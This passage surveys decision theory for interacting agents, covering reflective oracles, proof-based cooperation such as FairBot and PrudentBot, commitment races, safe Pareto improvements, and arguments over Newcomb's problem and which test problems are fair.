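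Suppose a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives more reward. On the same figures, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10*q*, where *q* is its credence that the world is risky, and the other arm at 0.3, so it avoids the trap whenever *q* is above 0.04. A designer could therefore have prevented most of the damage with an ordinary prior that gave risky worlds a probability of, say, 10%. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need that probability, but someone still has to decide which dangers to include among its hypotheses. With only two arms and two types of world, the researchers could list every danger. An agent in a larger environment would need some way to leave out far-fetched catastrophes, or its worst case would always be one of them.

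## Handling agents that predict one another

An agent that prepares for the worst case does not need to know what another agent will do, but it would often do better with a prediction. Prediction becomes circular when each agent is trying to predict the other. In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the matcher is going to choose heads, the mismatcher predicts this and chooses tails, but then the matcher predicts that and chooses tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

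If the matcher and the mismatcher each begin by simulating the other, the matcher runs the mismatcher, which runs the matcher, and neither ever reaches a decision. This happens even in games where a consistent pair of predictions exists. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can determine what an ordinary program will do but not what a program with its own halting oracle will do.

Game theorists avoid the circle by letting players randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. But someone has to list the players by hand when describing the game, and a program given only a raw description of its environment has no such list.

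### Reflective oracles

Mutual prediction becomes well defined with an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe. A program can ask the device whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is above some number *p*, and M may consult the same device. The rules are:

- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, the oracle answers no.
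- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule removes the paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can follow these rules for all programs that are certain to stop with an output of 0 or 1.

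An agent with two acts can then follow CDT by asking one question. Let U(1) and U(0) be the expected utilities of the acts under an intervention, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above one half, which is true exactly when act 1 is better. The described program may run the whole environment, including other agents of the same kind. It won't loop, because each of those agents only asks its own question and acts on the answer.

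In Matching Pennies, let *p* be the probability that the matcher chooses heads and *q* the probability that the mismatcher does. With act 1 as heads, the formula gives *q* for the matcher and 1 − *p* for the mismatcher. So the matcher chooses heads if *q* is above ½, and the mismatcher chooses heads if *p* is below ½. The only consistent solution is *p* = *q* = ½, where the oracle randomizes for both.

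Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions according to the rules, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is an oracle that produces it. This is the most complete formal foundation for CDT among interacting agents. Other agents are ordinary parts of the environment, and the randomization resembles the requirement that an act be ratifiable.

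Reflective oracles can handle agents that predict one another, but no program can fully implement such an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that programs can approximate some reflective oracles, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that they cannot approximate others. When an oracle can be approximated, a program's successive guesses converge on its behaviour, but convergence alone does not tell a designer when the guesses are accurate enough to act on.

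The construction also takes CDT's counterfactuals as given. The modeller supplies a program that computes what would happen after each act. In the game against an exact copy, this program changes one player's act and leaves the other's alone, so two such agents defect. The construction makes the theory precise, but it does not settle whether CDT's defenders or critics are right about these counterfactuals.

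Reflective oracles also help agents that have to learn about each other. Two Bayesian learners may each be too complex to appear among the other's hypotheses, which is known as the grain of truth problem. They avoid this problem if their hypotheses include every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, because that class contains the Bayesian agents that reason about it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that these Bayesian agents may still play badly in an unknown environment, but that agents using Thompson sampling come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. This does not guarantee cooperation, because always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

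### Cooperation by proof

Agents that read each other's code can do better than mutual defection if they act on what they read. The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, but two versions with even a trivial difference in their code both defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

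When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Call the programs F and G. Let A be the statement that F cooperates with G, let B be the statement that G cooperates with F, and let □ mean "PA proves that", as before.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves "if □B, then A" and "if □A, then B".
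2. PA also proves that if □(A and B), then □A and □B, because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. Combining these, PA proves "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, which says that PA proves any statement it can show to be true if provable, PA proves "A and B".

Each program finds its proof and cooperates. The same theorem leads an agent to take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem, so a self-fulfilling proof can help or harm depending on the code. If each program instead cooperated by default and defected only after proving that the other defects, the same four steps would prove mutual defection.

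The programs can be in different languages and even use somewhat different axioms. But FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, adds a requirement that the opponent provably defect against a program that always defects. It checks this using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, but PA cannot prove that FairBot defects without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

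CDT can account for all of this when the choice is which program to submit, because the opponent reads the program and the choice therefore affects what the opponent does. Against FairBot, a program that provably cooperates gets 2 and any other program gets at most 1, so FairBot is a best reply to itself. A CDT agent likewise rewrites itself to cooperate before someone copies it, because the rewrite also affects what the copy does.

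Real programs can search only a limited number of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and FairBots with a large enough limit still cooperate. A FairBot must also be able to prove things about its opponent, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, doubt that this is possible when the opponent is a large neural network.

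Programs that simulate one another can avoid an infinite regress by using a device from a paper by Oesterheld. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each run starts another until one cooperates without looking, which takes ten runs on average if ε is 0.1. A player that always defects against this program gets 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

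With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared random sequence that determines how many levels of simulation remain. These programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without the shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain all of these payoffs. But the result allows a large range of outcomes and does not determine which one the players will reach.

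### Slepnev's number game

In Slepnev's game, the choice among outcomes goes wrong. A person and a perfect predictor each write a number up to 10, and each receives that many dollars only if the total is at most 10. The person writes 9, so the predictor writes 1. Nine is the highest number the person can write that still gives the predictor something to gain by yielding, since if the person writes 10, the predictor gets nothing whatever it writes.

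Prediction hurts the predictor here because its number depends on the person's, while the person never works out what the predictor will do. Soares and Fallenstein compare the person's ignorance to the advantage of moving first. Nash equilibrium doesn't settle which numbers to write, since every pair that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, and so is the pair in which both write 10 and get nothing.

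The predictor could instead adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever the person writes. A person who knew this would write 5, and each would get $5. But if the person has already written 9 without considering the policy, neither gets anything. Whether the policy is good therefore depends on whether the person would have written a different number if the predictor's policy had been different. Policy selection takes this counterfactual as an input. The person can also adopt a policy, such as writing 9 whatever policy the predictor has. Choosing policies instead of numbers therefore doesn't determine which of them must take the other's policy as given.

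*Agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows the same effect in Newcomb's problem with two models. Both use PA and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and ZFC can prove that PA is sound. The agent follows proof-based UDT, so it looks for the best outcome it can prove an act leads to.

In one model, the predictor searches for proofs in PA without limit, while the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can't trace the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the prediction will match its act, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In the other model, the agent searches PA without limit and the predictor searches ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can now trace the predictor's search and work out what is in the box, but it can't prove in PA that a predictor using ZFC is reliable. It can prove that, given the box's contents, taking both boxes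 yields $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000.

One commenter suggested that two-boxing might be right for an agent that can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A designer could respond by giving the agent stronger axioms, but the example also shows that an agent that searches further can end up treating a useful correlation as a fact it has to accept.

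### Races to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other does the same. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who choose purely by consequences will often face this situation, because each gains by making a commitment that the other then has to accept.

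Who is first depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may discover that the other will not back down, and then its best choice is to give way, like the predictor facing a 9. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it early, before it has thought carefully about which commitments are wise.

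A commitment to be fair can also cause a disaster, because standards of fairness differ. Suppose agent B gets 10 units as long as agent A takes no more than 5, and each further unit for A reduces B's share by 2. Without an agreement, both get nothing. Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the gains, which gives 5 to A and 10 to B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 6.7 each. If A is committed to fighting anyone who offers it less than 6.7, and B to fighting anyone who offers it less than 10, every possible division leads to a fight.

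An agent can discourage high demands without refusing all of them. If the predictor in Slepnev's game thinks 5 is fair, it can respond to a 9 by writing 1 with probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise write a number that leaves both with nothing. A person who foresees this expects a little under $5 from writing 9, and so has no incentive to write it. The policy still costs the predictor money against someone who has committed to writing 9 whatever the predictor does, and it requires a standard of fairness.

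Agents may avoid making their commitments conditional even when doing so could prevent a conflict. A research agenda published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, considers a case in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each sees the other's commitment only after a delay. Either AI could promise to drop its demand if the two conflict. But that promise would encourage the other to demand more, so both may prefer to make their demands unconditional.

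### Improving the outcome without agreeing who wins

Most recent work tries to make clashes less harmful without settling who should give way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the problem of selecting an equilibrium "arguably unsolvable" and looks for commitments, known as safe Pareto improvements, that benefit every player however they would have played. It uses commitments that others can check after the game.

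Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has an extra option, conceding, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2 than conceding, so player 2 would never normally concede. Before playing, the players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" as mere tokens, and bind themselves to act on the result as follows:

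| Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

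Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Each player therefore faces the same strategic problem in the token game as in Chicken, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players would play both games the same way. If so, neither player is worse off, and they can sign the agreement even if each expects the other to swerve.

In Slepnev's game, an agreement of this kind can't help, even with payments between the players. Whenever the numbers add up to 10, the players already share all the available money, so the agreement has to leave those payoffs unchanged. A rescaling that leaves the payoffs unchanged for several different divisions leaves all payoffs unchanged, so a clash still pays zero. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens, an improvement exists in essentially every game whose payoffs don't always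 add up to the same amount.

Another approach keeps the agents' demands the same but changes what happens when those demands are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which each agent gets at least what it would have got by giving in completely. Suppose the person in Slepnev's game demands 9 and the predictor demands 5. The person would have got 5 by giving in, and the predictor would have got 1, so they could receive those amounts instead of nothing.

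The fallback could encourage higher demands. A person facing a predictor that insists on $5 gets $5 whether they demand $5 or $9, so they may as well try $9. If both reason this way and demand $9, each ends up with $1. An agent might therefore accept the fallback only if the other agent would have made the same demand without that acceptance. But the other agent could pass this test and still demand 60% instead of 50% because it expects the fallback to be available. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents would choose to take part under certain assumptions about their beliefs, but they also assume that the agents commit independently. The Center lists as unresolved the case in which one agent commits first and so influences the other.

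## Judging whether one procedure does better than another

A natural way to compare decision procedures is to apply them to the same problems and see which agents end up with more. Defenders of rival procedures usually agree about how much each agent would get, but they disagree about which problems should count and whether the totals show which procedure is rational.

### The argument from riches

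Gibbard and Harper put the case for one-boxing as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain't you rich? Meacham states the underlying principle that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, that is some reason to favour the first. Everyone accepts that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

Gibbard and Harper answered their own taunt, and Lewis agreed, that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Schwarz points out in *Why ain'cha rich?* that a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have had nothing. On this account, the one-boxer was offered more money but left $1,000 of it behind, whereas the two-boxer took everything offered.

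Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that causal decision theorists can consistently go on calling one-boxing irrational. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor fills the box when she predicts one-boxing, whatever the reason for it, so she does not reward irrationality as such. Greene thinks people who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational agents end up worse off here.

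Wells defends the reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and takes one box every month, while Green has green eyes and takes both. Blue gets far richer but forgoes $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar because, if the predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers tend to have the neural property she rewards and two-boxers tend to lack it.

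The analogy is weakest in that someone who changed decision theories before the scan might have changed the scan's result, whereas Green could not have acquired blue eyes by adopting a different theory.

### Problems in which other theories lose

EDT also fails if we judge decision theories by how rich their followers become. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, EDT's followers usually end up poorer than agents who would take one box whatever they saw. Gibbard and Harper used this case to argue that the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt supports theories that even evidential decision theorists think are crazy.

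Arntzenius offered a case in which CDT beats EDT. An agent bets on baseball games, and each bet comes with a perfect prediction of whether the agent will win it. Over ten games, the CDT agent bets on the Yankees and wins $7 on average, while the EDT agent bets on the Red Sox and loses $7 on average.

Meacham points out that an EDT agent that could bind itself in advance would avoid both losses, while a CDT agent with the same ability can still end up poor in Newcomb's problem. So the principle that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used to excuse Eve's expulsion from Eden would also remove the best replies to the argument from riches.

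Schwarz reports that Arif Ahmed gives a different answer. Ahmed thinks we should compare agents only with others who have the same information when they choose. Among bettors who hear the same prediction, those who back the Red Sox always end up $1 better off than those who back the Yankees, so EDT does better on this comparison. EDT does worse over the series because its followers hear bad news nine times out of ten, while CDT's followers hear good news nine times out of ten. Schwarz objects that judging agents this way assumes that they should maximize expected utility conditional on their acts, which is what EDT says.

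Wells considers Arntzenius's argument subtly unsound and constructs a replacement, the Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000. Paying has no effect on the contents. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay, then sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take the box for free. She turns it off if the box holds the bill and she expects the agent to pay. Otherwise she tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

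If the predictor is perfect, EDT assigns these values after the agent looks:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | certainly the cheque: $3,000 | cheque with probability 1/3: −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | cheque with probability 2/3: $2,667 | certainly the bill: −$4,000 |

So an EDT agent that looks pays for the box whatever it sees. Before looking, it values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it for free at $1,000. It therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, and loses $1,000 a round on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a round on average.

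Wells argues that this comparison is fair because a coin toss determines the box's contents in the same way for every agent. An evidential decision theorist could object that the agents began with different information, since each knew what it would do after looking. But that objection treats a theory's own later advice as bad luck, which is odd when comparing theories. The result does not extend to every theory derived from EDT. An agent that uses EDT to choose a policy in advance looks at the light and takes the box for free, because no other policy has a higher expected value than the $1,000 this one has.

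In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rational choice is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they have. A two-boxer can say that taking the second box always adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left in the first.

### Which problems are fair tests

Any theory will look bad if someone sets out to punish its followers. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and people with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT endorsers eat better, but only because they were offered better food, so the result is not evidence for CDT.

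Greene excludes such cases by requiring problems to be theory-extensional, meaning that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's theory. Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor responds to the choice she expects and anyone can make that choice for any reason. Greene also requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, so that their mistakes don't count against the theory they follow.

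Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower condition, calling a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. They hold that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in all such problems. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this doesn't specify what kind of dependence matters. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often beat FDT. If the dependence must be causal, a defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't influence.

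In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz tests these conditions with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as usual, but the demon who fills them has tried to predict what the agent would do in the *original* problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if the agent would take one. Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If they do, agents who would two-box in the original problem usually get $1,001,000, and agents who would one-box there usually get $1,000.

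Newcomb's Revenge meets Greene's condition, since the demon responds to a choice rather than a theory. It fails Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, because that choice belongs to a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's Problem. The demon favours people disposed to one-box in Newcomb's Problem and people disposed to two-box in Newcomb's Revenge.

A designer might care less about fairness than about how often each problem will arise. If the demons never make mistakes, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 each time the agent meets Newcomb's problem and costs $1,000,000 each time it meets Newcomb's Revenge. The disposition therefore makes money overall only if the original problem is at least slightly more common. One reader of Schwarz's post argued that the original is much more common, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character,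 while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that this argument may assume people care only about money or pleasure. Someone who also values integrity, or other people's welfare, may have reason under CDT to be trustworthy.

An updateless agent can take both problems into account, because its policy covers both. If it thinks Newcomb's Revenge is more likely, it will take both boxes in the original problem too. So Schwarz's case does not refute every theory that permits one-boxing, but it shows that a designer cannot prove one theory better than another by testing them on Newcomb's problem alone.

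Schwarz thinks the disagreement about fairness comes from a disagreement about when two agents face the same choice. Different answers favour different agents:

| Agents face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Ten baseball bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| their information when they choose | one-boxers do better | two-boxers do better | Red Sox backers do better |
| the facts outside their control | two-boxers do better | two-boxers do better | Yankees backers do better |
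| the general set-up, whatever they have seen | one-boxers do better | one-boxers do better | Yankees backers do better |

Ahmed uses the standard in the top row, Schwarz uses the one in the middle row, and supporters of FDT use something like the one in the bottom row. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his choice without assuming what he wants to prove, and he doesn't think the others can either.

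### Making everyone follow a theory

Sjölander avoids sorting choices into types by asking which decision theory would produce the highest average utility if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow it, perhaps through education. He writes this average as E(U(*d*)), where *d* is the theory that an intervention sets for everyone.

He first assumes that the agents' models of the world are correct and that a theory affects utility only through the act it selects. Under those assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT or any other theory that leads everyone to the same act.

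A theory that Sjölander calls personal decision theory can do better still. Each agent asks what would be best for itself, whereas CDT, as he defines it, uses the average effect in the population. Suppose 60% of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the rest would get the reverse. With correct models, everyone smokes under CDT and the average utility is 0.6, while under personal decision theory each person makes the choice that is best for them and the average is 1.

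Newcomb's problem violates the assumption that a theory matters only through the act, because the agent's theory may also influence the prediction. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. CDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. The averages are:

CDT: *x* + *z* × (1 − P(predicted to two-box, if everyone follows CDT))

EDT: *z* × (1 − P(predicted to two-box, if everyone follows EDT))

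Let Δ be the first of these probabilities minus the second, which is the effect that the choice of theory has on the prediction. CDT then does better than EDT when

Δ < *x*/*z*

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so CDT does better only if switching theories would change fewer than one prediction in a thousand. If the predictor would expect two-boxing from 60% of the population under CDT and 40% under EDT, then Δ is 0.2, and the average payoffs are $401,000 for CDT and $600,000 for EDT.

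EDT itself recommends one-boxing if the share of two-boxers whom the predictor expects to two-box exceeds the share of one-boxers whom she expects to two-box by more than *x*/*z*. That difference can be large even if Δ is zero. For example, a predictor might use only people's education, which influences the theory they later adopt. Her predictions would correlate with their choices, but making everyone follow EDT would not change her predictions and would cost each person $1,000. This is the situation in Bluecomb. Sjölander's measure therefore supports Wells's analogy when the predictor relies on traits that a person's theory doesn't affect, and counts against it when she can detect the theory itself.

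Sjölander also considers theories that randomize. Let *q*(*p*) be the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing from agents who two-box with probability *p*. Always taking both boxes is best if *q* always rises more slowly than *x*/*z*, and always taking one is best if it always rises faster. Otherwise, the best theory may use the probability at which *q* rises at exactly that rate. With the usual prizes and *q*(*p*) = *p*², for example, the best probability of two-boxing is 0.0005, which earns only 25 cents more on average than never two-boxing.

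The measure is precise but not neutral between the theories, because it evaluates a decision theory by the effects of an intervention, as CDT evaluates acts. When EDT scores better on it in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that could choose its theory before the prediction would also prefer EDT. A causal decision theorist can accept all of Sjölander's results and still take both boxes.

### How the predictor works

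The size of Δ depends on how the predictor makes her forecast, which most versions of Newcomb's problem leave out. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that people have failed to agree about the problem for 57 years because they have not considered it in concrete terms.

Neal describes predictors that could exist today, which would use statistical patterns in facts about the participants, such as their age, school grades or birthplace. Such a predictor would make many mistakes, but EDT recommends one-boxing even when predictions are barely better than chance. Neal thinks people facing this predictor should clearly take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Facts like a birthplace don't depend on a person's decision theory, so Δ would be close to zero and two-boxing would also do better by Sjölander's measure.

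Neal argues, however, that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. Functionalism holds that a mind consists in how a process works, not in what it is made of. On this view, the simulation would be conscious and have experiences just like the real participant's. Participants then could not tell whether they were real or simulated, so CDT recommends taking one box, as it does for other agents that may be simulations. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

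Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. This would resolve much of the conflict between CDT and the argument from riches, since the most accurate predictors make one-boxers richest. Some conflict would remain, because a brain scan might detect which theory a person follows without simulating their thoughts. Even if the scan were often wrong, Δ could easily exceed 0.001, so one-boxers would be richer on average while CDT still recommended two-boxing.

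Simulating a person is beyond present technology, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it. A designer should therefore expect very accurate predictors of programs to be much more common than very accurate predictors of people. The designer also can't assume these predictors all use simulation, since some might rely on proofs.

### Acts, theories and commitments

Greene traces the dispute to what each side is testing. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who varies the treatment, controls for everything else and observes how patients do. In Greene's thought experiments, the theorist starts with the agent's beliefs and imagines a situation in which they match the real chances. The theorist then varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it doesn't cause, and compares the average results.

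Two-boxing does better by $1,000 if the theorist varies the act, but theories that recommend one-boxing do better if the theorist varies the agent's decision theory. Both results hold whether or not the boxes are transparent. When a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so smoking does better on both tests. Both tests measure causal effects, which is why Greene thinks one-boxing is compatible with the general aims of CDT.

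Greene tests theories because he thinks rationality should not be a handicap. Among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. He calls theories based on this idea success-first theories, but no existing one fully satisfies him. McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes if nobody warned it about the prediction, because it had no chance to make a resolution. The causal version of Meacham's rule requires the agent to specify the probability, prior to any evidence, of finding itself at a time before the prediction. If that probability is below about 0.001, the rule recommends taking both boxes. Greene doubts that anyone can specify such a probability, and suggests that FDT might not need it.

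Greene holds that the rational theory for a set of fair problems is the one whose adoption gets the best results. If a theory correctly judges that a rival would be a better choice for those problems, it is not the rational one to follow. A rational theory must therefore recommend itself, but that isn't enough, since maximin recommends itself in Pettigrew's test without getting good results. Greene also suspects that no theory is best for all fair problems, in which case a theory could recommend itself for one range of problems and not for another. If a predictor makes her forecast before an agent exists, Greene thinks a comparison of results tests whatever produced the agent, such as a programmer, and not the agent's own rationality.

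Many causal decision theorists instead judge single acts. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls it standard lore that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. The essay separates the question of what an agent should do from that of what an engineer should build. On this view, CDT doesn't have to recommend itself, because the best disposition to have may lead to irrational acts. Schwarz adds that an agent that bound itself to one-boxing in advance would only be carrying out a plan when the time came, not *deciding* to one-box.

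The essay also doubts that the engineer needs a new decision theory, because the engineer could build a CDT agent and change what it cares about. Suppose each player in the game against an exact copy values the other's payoff as much as its own. Cooperating is then worth 4 if the copy cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2 in those same cases. CDT recommends cooperating because it is worth more in both. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would rather suffer than pay a blackmailer, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave it alone.

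This works well for an engineer who can choose the agent's values, but less well for a designer who wants a procedure that serves whatever values it is given. A proud agent will also accept a loss to hurt blackmailers even when doing so deters nobody. The essay concedes that such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but treats that situation as too rare to matter.

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to reconcile the two sides by giving them separate subjects. Decision theory would cover which acts are rational, and commitment theory would cover how an agent should bind its future self to act irrationally. Commitment theory centres on the "great commitment", a decision to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied illustrates it with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert.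 A driver who is very good at predicting people will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Paying gains him nothing after they arrive, but a hitchhiker who has made the great commitment pays anyway, which is why she rescued him.

Meacham's rule is very similar, but the resulting act counts as rational for Meacham and not under commitment theory. Wei Dai objected that adopting commitment theory means giving up too early on a more elegant account, in which an agent always does what is rational. Schmied doesn't fully accept commitment theory either, and thinks a complete justification would have to settle metaphysical questions that the theory is meant to avoid.

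Under commitment theory, the ordinary theory of choice need not recommend itself, and that failure is the reason to make the commitment. But the commitment must be stable, because it is worthless if the agent drops it once the driver has reached the city. Schmied calls making the commitment tautologically good, but how much good it does depends on when the agent makes it and who has already examined the agent. Schmied thinks people have little to worry about, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough for the timing to matter. A program cannot count on that, because someone may already have a copy of its original code, as in Retro Blackmail.
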